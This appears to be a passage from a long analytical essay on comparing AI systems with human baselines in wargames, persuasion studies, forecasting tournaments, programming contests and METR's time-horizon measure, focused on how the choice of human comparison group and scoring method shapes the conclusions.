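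The number of actions and their aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers had a model write out the discussion between the players on a team or asked it directly for the team's actions. The written discussions contained little real interaction between the players. The simulations also could not account for the players' backgrounds or personal preferences. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use a model in place of a particular comparison group, because describing the players as diplomats or generals may not make the model behave like them.

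These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the list of actions on which models differ from experts has probably changed. "About half" is still hard to interpret, because two groups of experts would not choose identically either. The natural standard for judging a model would be how much those groups agree with each other.

A sample of ordinary citizens would also help. Research on political decisions gives some reason to think that a wargame can be informative without experts. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) reviewed experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups reacted more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Many of the gaps in their opinions came from basic differences in who belongs to each group, rather than from the elites' expertise.

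If experts and the public also respond similarly in crisis decisions, a model that departs from experts on half the actions may depart from the public on much the same ones. The model would then lack something people share, not specialist knowledge. If the public instead chooses as the model does, expertise would more likely explain the difference. A study with experts alone can't distinguish these cases. Kertzer's review does not make experts unnecessary, because similar reactions to a change in a survey question do not imply equal skill at managing a crisis over several rounds, where knowledge of weapons, alliances and procedure may matter much more.

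### Persuasion

Some studies find language models as persuasive as human persuaders or more so, while others find them less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of this variation to the context of each study. The skill of the human persuaders may also explain some of it.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used paid online participants. Persuaders tried to talk people into right or wrong answers on a quiz, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet convinced more of them than the human persuaders did. The human persuaders had a financial reason to try but were not chosen for their persuasiveness, so a good salesperson or debater might still beat the model.

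Hackenburg and colleagues tested this objection. Their weakest pool followed the same protocol, with 132 online workers earning £12 an hour and the top tenth receiving a £10 bonus. The AI's 8.2-point lead over this pool was 28% smaller against professional canvassers and 44% smaller against elite debaters. The AI still beat both stronger pools, which supported a much bolder claim despite the smaller leads.

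The researchers let the debaters vote on which policy positions everyone would argue, which should have favoured the humans. The AI also had an advantage, because its instructions were to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which helps explain why expertise closed so little of the gap. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims than before, but this was an increase of only 1.6 claims, and their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Debating champions may have spent years learning to choose and defend good arguments, but this task rewarded supplying the most information.

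The rules may also have held the professionals back. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, although people who persuade by text for a living might do both. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting so nobody could secretly use AI, and acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down.

Recruiting another person from the same groups seems unlikely to reverse the result. The researchers estimate that a new person from any of the groups would have less than one chance in 1,000 of being more persuasive than the AI, assuming that persuasiveness follows a normal distribution within each group.

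The AI's lead also shrank with time. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was then 1.5 points. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

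## Forecasting tournaments against the public, regulars and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited five groups of people to see how an AI's lead depends on its rivals. A single leaderboard from a forecasting contest can also show this dependence. Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for public events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. In the Summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. It was also 37th of the 51 entrants who forecast on more than 75% of the questions, in the bottom 30% of that group.

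*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, gives both ranks for that season and two later ones. In the table, "regulars" are entrants who forecast on more than 75% of a season's questions.

| Season | Model behind the bot | Rank among all entrants | Rank among regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 (top 7%) | 37th of 51 (top 73%) |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 (top 4%) | 23rd of 42 (top 55%) |
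| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 (top 3%) | 33rd of 54 (top 61%) |

The bot's place is the same in both columns because everyone who finished above it was a regular. About 500 other entrants in each 2025 season, and more than 1,000 in Spring 2026, all finished below it. The Cup ranks people by total points rather than accuracy, which makes this result much less surprising.

Each forecast earns points according to how it compares with other people's forecasts on the same question. An average forecast or a skipped question earns about zero. In a season of about fifty questions, someone who averages 5 points on all fifty finishes with 250, ahead of someone who averages 20 points on only ten and finishes with 200. A below-average forecaster who answers every question builds up a negative total and finishes behind people who hardly took part. But a bot that is slightly better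 than average and never skips a question will pass most of the occasional entrants, possibly including some who forecast better than it does.

The regulars are a fairer test of accuracy because they answered most of the same questions. But they are self-selected, and people who do well early in a season have more reason to continue. The full field is even more mixed, since Metaculus (2026) invites "forecasters new and experienced". Neither column shows how the bot would do against a casual entrant on the questions both answered.

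Whether a bot appears to improve can depend on the comparison group. Between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, Metaculus's bot fell from 23rd to 33rd, and its standing among regulars also fell. But its percentile among all entrants improved because the number of entrants had doubled.

Metaculus's bots simply give a language model a fixed prompt and a summary of the news. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a specialised bot from the company Preseen came third in the same Spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans. On 20 August 2026, bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, nonetheless considers such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Bots can't win prizes in the Cup (Metaculus, 2026), and with fifty questions,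 luck has a large effect on the rankings. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings in July, only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots was 40th.

### How the scores work

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared error between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

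For contests between two forecasters or teams, Metaculus uses a *head-to-head score*, which Metaculus describes as essentially a difference in log scores. With the usual scaling, the score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(*a*/*b*)

where *a* is the probability that the first forecaster gave to what actually happened, and *b* is the probability that the second gave to it. Suppose a bot gives an event an 80% chance and a human professional gives it 60%.

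| | Bot's Brier score | Professional's Brier score | Bot's head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | +29 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | −69 |

The bot can lose more points than it can gain because its forecast is more extreme. The penalty grows quickly as forecasts approach 0% or 100%. If the bot forecasts 99%, the professional forecasts 90% and the event doesn't happen, the bot scores −230. It would need eight successes like the one in the table to make up that loss. This is probably why 38% of the winning bots in a Fall 2025 survey capped their probabilities.

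### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots. Each includes a contest with ten *Pro forecasters*, whom Metaculus picks and pays to serve as its professional benchmark. In Spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the Pros forecast on 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined the Pros' forecasts the same way.

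Choosing the bots on separate questions is good practice because the ten best of 173 will have had some luck, and their luck on the 198 questions used to select them doesn't carry over to the 99 used for the comparison. Metaculus, by contrast, hand-picks the Pros.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros for each contest up to Spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the score for the latest contest. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

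| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. If the Pros gave it 70%, the bots gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would be less than a fifth of a percentage point below the Pros' 70%.

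Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. But the p-value implies the interval in the last row, which is wider than the one for Spring, so either team could still be several points better than the other. Chance could also easily explain the change between Spring and Summer 2026, but the improvement since Q2 2025 is far too large to be luck.

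The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus thinks the later addition of numeric and multiple-choice questions may explain part of the Pros' larger lead in early 2025. By Spring 2026 the bots were ahead on numeric questions, though there were only 21 such questions.

In the Spring tournament, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, a split that would be rare between two evenly matched teams. The average was nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 64% figure does not show that the Pros were the better team, because a forecaster can win most questions and still have the worse average. For example, if events happen 80% of the time, someone who always says 90% will score better on four questions out of five than someone who always says 80%, but will have a worse average. The average score is the better guide to accuracy, but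 it depends heavily on a few questions with large margins.

### Which bots, and one at a time or together

When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament into one team, it scored −12.08 against the Pros. The top ten bots made up less than 4% of that team, so they had little influence on its median forecast. Many of the others were weaker, and they probably shared mistakes that a median can't cancel, because bots often rely on the same few language models and news services.

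In the spring, Metaculus tested teams of bots of many sizes. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about fifty bots. The summer data could support a claim that AI is level with professionals or that it trails them by 12 points, depending on which bots are chosen to represent AI.

Pros did better against the bots in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In Summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. In the spring they had taken nine of the top ten, although the bot team's score was already close to the Pro team's. One explanation is that the bots gained more than the Pros from being combined into a team.

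These rankings also use total points, and the Pros answered nearly every question. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points per question would have put it fifth, ahead of six of the ten Pros. That average is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 11 to 35, and the questions it skipped may have been hard. Still, the claim that nine of ten Pros beat every bot depends partly on how many questions each forecaster answered, as the Cup rankings do. Metaculus considers the team contest more rigorous, because luck is more likely to misplace someone in a ranking that includes more individuals.

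*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including Pros, now use language models, so the Pros are not a baseline for unaided human judgment either. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If AI tools keep helping people, the human baseline will rise as the bots improve, and a tied score will mean that bots working alone match professionals who may have AI assistance.

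### ForecastBench and its two human groups

Metaculus asks its Pros for new forecasts each season, while ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, still uses forecasts that people made in July 2024. Its two human reference points are the median forecast of members of the public and the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

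Half the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites. ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always says 50% would score 50. A forecaster who gave every actual outcome a probability of 68.9% would also score 68.9, which Harford describes as much better than guesswork but much worse than omniscience.

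The public's median forecast once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The benchmark was still using the public's answers from 2024, so the drop came from 20 more AI entries passing them. Developers can submit several versions of a system, so the public's rank also depends partly on how many versions they enter. The difference in scores is a better measure of the gap.

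Yet a year later, Harford put ordinary language models at just over 61, slightly below the public. This is probably because ForecastBench keeps separate leaderboards for systems that get tools and current market prices and systems that get only the question. Whether AI beats the public on this benchmark depends on which of these systems are compared.

### The parity claim and Good Judgment's reply

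In July 2026 the news that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters came in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system was from the company Cassi AI, which combines forecasts from several models after searching for recent information. For each leading system, the institute calculated a one-sided p-value on the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecaster median:

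| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a shortfall at least as large as Cassi's would occur about 41% of the time. The other p-values are also too high to establish a difference, but they are weaker evidence of equality, because a moderate real difference could easily produce a p-value of 0.14.

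On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened before. Seventeen submissions had also passed the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

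The institute cautioned that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It added that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. It argued that the human baseline came from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cited randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.

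This is a good reason to doubt that ForecastBench measures the best that superforecasters can do for a client, but it is a weaker objection to comparing them with AI systems on the benchmark. The AI systems also gave only one forecast on each market question, so they couldn't revise either. The superforecasters' median already benefits from combining many people's judgments, although it lacks anything they might have gained from discussion.

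Good Judgment also objected to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment thinks these amount to data look-ups, very different from the unfamiliar geopolitical problems its clients bring. A contest on such problems might well produce a different result, but Good Judgment offered little evidence of what that result would be. It said language models had not matched superforecasters in its own client work, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

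Its other evidence came from interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. In a test by the Financial Times, an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently done better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. They were right, which gave them a perfect Brier score of 0, but a market forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006. A log score penalises a wrong forecast of 100% without limit, so it would take many such meetings to show that this much confidence was justified.

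Finally, Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead over bots at Metaculus, quoting the description "by a large margin". That described the results available in July, which ended with Q2 2025. Good Judgment had complained about an out-of-date human baseline, but its own evidence about AI was out of date within six weeks. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the Spring result of −1.25 on 2 September, and the summer gap was even smaller.

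Writers who cited the institute's result did not always include its caveats. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the July announcement and the Metaculus Cup. "Equal" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but "beat" is harder to justify from contests in which the Pros still finished narrowly ahead as a team and took the top four individual places.

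### What the market questions measure

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment suggested that the leading systems might mostly copy this price. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. In August, Dominus (2026) examined this possibility in *The Copier Line* by calculating how a forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would score.

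| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than a coin toss without the market price, and when they were given it, they scored worse than if they had copied it. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying would have. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Both they and Cassi's system seem to have improved on it, so copying alone can't explain why either did so well.

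Dominus also tested 527 entries against a harder standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Two did significantly better before a correction for multiple tests: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). None did after the correction, which is necessary because some of 527 forecasters will seem to beat the market by luck.

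Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had named both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as a benchmark before anyone knew how they would perform. The institute named Cassi's system because it was already leading on much the same data, so its success in the new test is partly a result of that selection.

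The analysis also found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although none of their forecasts changed. The cause is the way ForecastBench compares people and systems that answered different questions. It calculates each forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, a difference *d*, and adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, *C*:

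index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so *d* is fixed at −0.0173. But as new questions resolved, the market's forecasts for them were less accurate, and *C* rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. Putting these values into the formula gives the two published scores.

The drift makes it misleading to compare scores from different dates, though scores from the same day are still comparable because they all use the same *C*. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8. A reader who compared that 80.3 with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would think the humans were still well ahead, but by then they were a point behind.

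ForecastBench averages a forecaster's market and dataset scores, so those 57 market questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, as much as the 521 dataset questions combined.

### One system against a crowd

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that ForecastBench compares a single language model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A model could do worse than that median and still be better than the typical superforecaster. Harford's article gives 68.9 as the score of "the typical superforecaster", but the figure appears to be the crowd's. If so, an AI that scores 68.8 has probably outperformed most individual superforecasters, a stronger result than Harford's wording suggests.

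The objection has less force for the newest systems. Cassi's system combines several models, so comparing it with a human crowd is closer to comparing two crowds. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?* describes research by Tetlock in which the combined forecasts of several language models were about as accurate as those of human forecasters. Metaculus's team contest is the cleaner comparison because it combines the predictions of ten forecasters on each side by the same method.

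Comparisons also need to treat the model's and the humans' forecasts equally after they are collected. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a claim by Phan and colleagues that a language model had beaten a crowd of human forecasters on 177 questions whose answers were already known. The model's Brier score was 0.0999 and the crowd's was 0.0952, where lower is better. The model took the lead, with 0.0934, only after the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports that the result did not hold up on other questions. A model tested on past events may also have seen the answers in its training data or found them while searching the web.

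Someone buying forecasts may care more about cost than about comparing equal numbers of forecasters. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, while Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A buyer who can afford the team should compare the AI with the team's combined forecast. For most everyday questions, nobody would hire a team, so the relevant comparison is with the buyer's own guess.

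### Keeping the human baseline current

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. Until it publishes them, the parity claim rests on forecasts from 39 people on one day in July 2024. Superforecasters might do better now that they have AI tools, or worse if recent questions are harder for people than the adjustment assumes.

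Good Judgment worries that the results of another one-off round will go out of date too. It would prefer a continuing contest that is updated regularly and uses questions from people who have real decisions to make. Metaculus already collects new human forecasts every season, but only on about a hundred questions, because its Pros have to research each one. At the level of variation seen in Spring 2026, narrowing the margin of error from 3.6 points to 1 would take about 1,300 questions.

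## Programming contests and timed engineering work

Programming contests are a convenient way to compare AI with people because every entrant gets the same problems, a computer runs each submitted program against hidden tests, and the ranking is available within hours. But the human entrants differ between contests, ranging from anyone with an internet connection to a dozen invited finalists.

In 2022 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaCode ranked, on average, in the top 54.3% of entrants in contests on the website Codeforces. DeepMind worked out this ranking after the contests had ended, based on where AlphaCode's solutions would have placed it. The same solutions gave it an estimated rating in the top 28% of people who had entered a Codeforces contest in the previous six months. A likely reason for the difference is that frequent competitors, who tend to be stronger, count in every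 contest they enter but only once in a list of users.

OpenAI's o3, announced at the end of 2024, had an estimated Codeforces rating of about 2,700, higher than almost everyone else's on the site. But the winner of a 21 November 2026 contest in the site's top division, which requires a rating of at least 1,900, was rated 3,659, according to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). Under the Elo formula, o3 would score less than 1% of the points on average against that winner.

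The same article describes an informal test of newer models on a problem that only the winner, out of 519 contestants, had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a solution in twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in fifteen and a half. Both solutions gave the right answer in all 10,000 cases the testers checked, though the testers did not submit them to Codeforces. The headline contrasts GPT's 12 minutes with the champion's 109, which is counted from the start of the contest. The champion finished an easier version of the problem at minute 70 and then took about 39 minutes to solve the hard one, still roughly three times as long as the models took. Contestants also had seven problems to solve in two hours, while the models got one at a time.

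Claude Opus 5.5 answered with a command to run a test program rather than with a solution, but the testers had switched off its tools for that attempt. Gemini could write files and run programs, so the test is a poor guide to which model is best.

### Students, teams and finalists

The table lists the main contest results since AlphaCode.

| Contest | Human entrants | AI result | How the AI took part |
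|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics olympiad (IOI) 2025 | 330 secondary-school students | OpenAI: 6th | Live, in an online track |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | University teams of three | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems; Google: 10 of 12 | Live, outside the official ranking |
| AtCoder finals 2025, heuristic | 12 finalists | OpenAI: 2nd | Live exhibition |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 804 participants | Sakana AI: 1st | Live |
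| AtCoder finals 2026 | 12 finalists in each division | OpenAI: 1st in both | Live exhibition |
| IOI 2026 | 375 secondary-school students | NVIDIA: above the top student | Live, but unofficial and unsupervised |

*IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026) counts 375 participants from 92 countries and territories at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Countries usually send four students. This limit keeps out the fifth-best student in a strong country, who could probably beat most of the field. Adults can't enter, so even first place doesn't show that a system is better than the best programmers.

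OpenAI's system finished behind only five students at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It had the same five-hour limit and submission limit as the students. A year earlier, OpenAI's entry had reached the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) cites a gold-level result for o3 on the 2024 olympiad, but OpenAI announced o3 only after that contest, so the placing was retrospective.

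Entering a model in a live contest has two advantages over estimating where it would have placed in a past one. The problems are new, so the answers can't be in the model's training data, and the developer has to commit to a system before seeing the problems.

A gold medal also means different things in different contests. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the olympiad gives gold to about the top twelfth of contestants, which would be around 27 of the 330 students in 2025. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave gold to four teams at its 2025 finals, and the fourth-placed team solved nine of the 12 problems.

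Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its Gemini system would have come second "if compared with the university teams". OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the contest's official judge assessed its submissions alongside the students', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that Gemini worked remotely and started ten minutes after the teams, and that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. Both systems had the same five hours as the students. But each team of three students shared one computer, and OpenAI used several models, one of which solved only the hardest problem.

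### Equal time and unequal attempts

At the 2026 olympiad, a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on any olympiad's problems. The organisers did not supervise the run.

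The students and the system could each submit 50 programs per problem, but the system could write far more than it submitted. In each round of the general version of the method, a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. Software picks and submits ten that differ from one another, and their scores guide the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions and can involve 1,000 programs, which no student could write in the time.

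On the 2025 problems, the larger of two NVIDIA models averaged 304 points when it wrote one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. The gold threshold that year was 438.3, so only the higher score would have earned a gold medal. That score is the relevant one for someone who wants a working program and can pay for the attempts, but the lower score is a better guide to the result of asking the model once.

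### Twelve finalists or 804 entrants

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 people to each division of its annual finals. Contestants in the algorithm division solve problems with exact answers. Those in the heuristic division work on a problem too hard to solve perfectly, such as planning many deliveries, and are ranked by how good their solutions are. For the 2026 algorithm final, AtCoder awarded points for top-30 finishes in its 2025 Grand Contests and invited the 12 people with the most points.

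In the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, Przemysław Dębiak scored about 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model beat the other 11 finalists. A year later, OpenAI won both divisions. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

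In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points by solving all five problems, including two that no finalist solved. The runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) adds that the system had no internet access but used extra computation during the contest. OpenAI sponsored the event, and its entry was an exhibition, although AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists an extra 600,000 yen for a winner who also beat the AI.

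Between the two finals, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people, using $1,300 of computation. OpenAI's wins in the finals are stronger evidence that AI can beat elite programmers, even though first among 13 sounds less impressive than first among 805. The finalists had qualified by doing well in a whole year of such contests, whereas many of the 804 probably offered little competition, and an open contest may attract few of the very best. However, each division of the finals was a single contest.

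### A high rating from uneven results

A rating can mislead even when the AI and the people face the same problems. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high four hours per contest to improve its programs, then calculated where each result would have placed. They compared its overall standing with that of people who had entered at least five contests, which excluded those who had tried only once or twice.

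AtCoder gives each result a *performance* number, usually between 0 and 3,500, based on the person's rank in that contest. It then combines a person's performances into a rating that rewards very good results but does not penalise poor ones, to encourage people to enter often and take risks. The model o4-mini-high had a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8%, but its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%.

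The model also had an unusual spread of results for its rating:

| | Performance of 1600 or more | Performance of 2400 or more |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high, rating 2104 | 32.5% of contests | 5.0% |
| People with ratings of 2050–2150 | 56.2% | 4.0% |

The AI system reached the top about as often as people with similar ratings, but it had a good result much less often. In that respect it resembled people rated between 1600 and 1700, who reached 1600 in 33.9% of contests. A rating of 2100 would therefore overstate how well it is likely to do in a single contest.

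The rating also depends on how many contests count. When Imajuku and colleagues recalculated it from the model's results in ten representative contests, it fell from 2104 to 1386, or from the top 11.8% to the top 48.2%. Ratings based on few contests tend to be too low, and none of the model's best results were among the ten. The model's average performance changed much less, from 1520 to 1411. Imajuku and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems by their average performance.

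Neither measure compares the model and people under equal working conditions. The model generated more than 100 programs for a contest, which a person could not realistically do in four hours. But some contests had given people one or two weeks, while the model still had four hours. Its average performance was lower in the long contests (1307) than in the short ones (1677).

Results can be uneven in contests with exact answers too. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* compares o4-mini-high with contestants on olympiad problems. On one problem, the system scored 28.6 points (out of 100) higher than the average contestant. It scored below average on the others, and on two of those it scored less than half the gold medallists' average. The conditions were not matched, but the average contestant's score hardly changed between problems, so most of the variation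 in the gap came from the AI. Much stronger systems have since appeared, and OpenAI's clean sweep at AtCoder suggests that the best ones now have fewer weaknesses in contest programming.

### How METR turns human times into a horizon

Contest problems are short, self-contained and written to be interesting. Ordinary software work rarely comes with a ranking of engineers, so researchers have to recruit engineers and time them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses such times to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long people take, not how long the AI works.

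Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They recruited *baseliners*, people paid to do the same tasks as the AI, and used their times to rate each task. They then ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its results:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β is 0.86, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its horizon. This fits the paper's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

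The formula uses human times only in the ratio *t*/*h*. If METR replaced its baseliners with people who took twice as long on every task, each agent's horizon would double without any change in the agents' abilities.

The baseliners for the longer tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were skilled but new to the particular code and problem. METR employees provided the times for the shortest tasks, which take only seconds. Researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 169 tasks because they had no suitable human times.

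### Counting only the people who finished

The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones, or 51%. (An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%.) Kwa and colleagues rated most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times alone, which limits the influence of one very slow person.

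Leaving out failures makes long tasks look shorter. Suppose six engineers would need 2, 4, 6, 12, 16 and 24 hours to finish a task, but all of them stop after eight hours. The three who finish have a geometric mean of 3.6 hours, while the mean for all six would be 7.8. An AI that completes the task then gets credit for a 3.6-hour task, even though a typical engineer in the group would need about twice as long. The medians in *ARC-AGI-3* include only people who finished the level, so they have a similar problem.

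Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because some people lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and these failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early on a difficult task and move on to one where they could expect to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes task ratings too short and so understates AI performance, especially on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

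Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the AI agents. It came out at around an hour and a half, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, so by this measure it was already ahead of the professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with an AI's horizon. Even so, an AI with a two-hour horizon may do better than many of the people whose times define a two-hour task.

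### Contractors and maintainers

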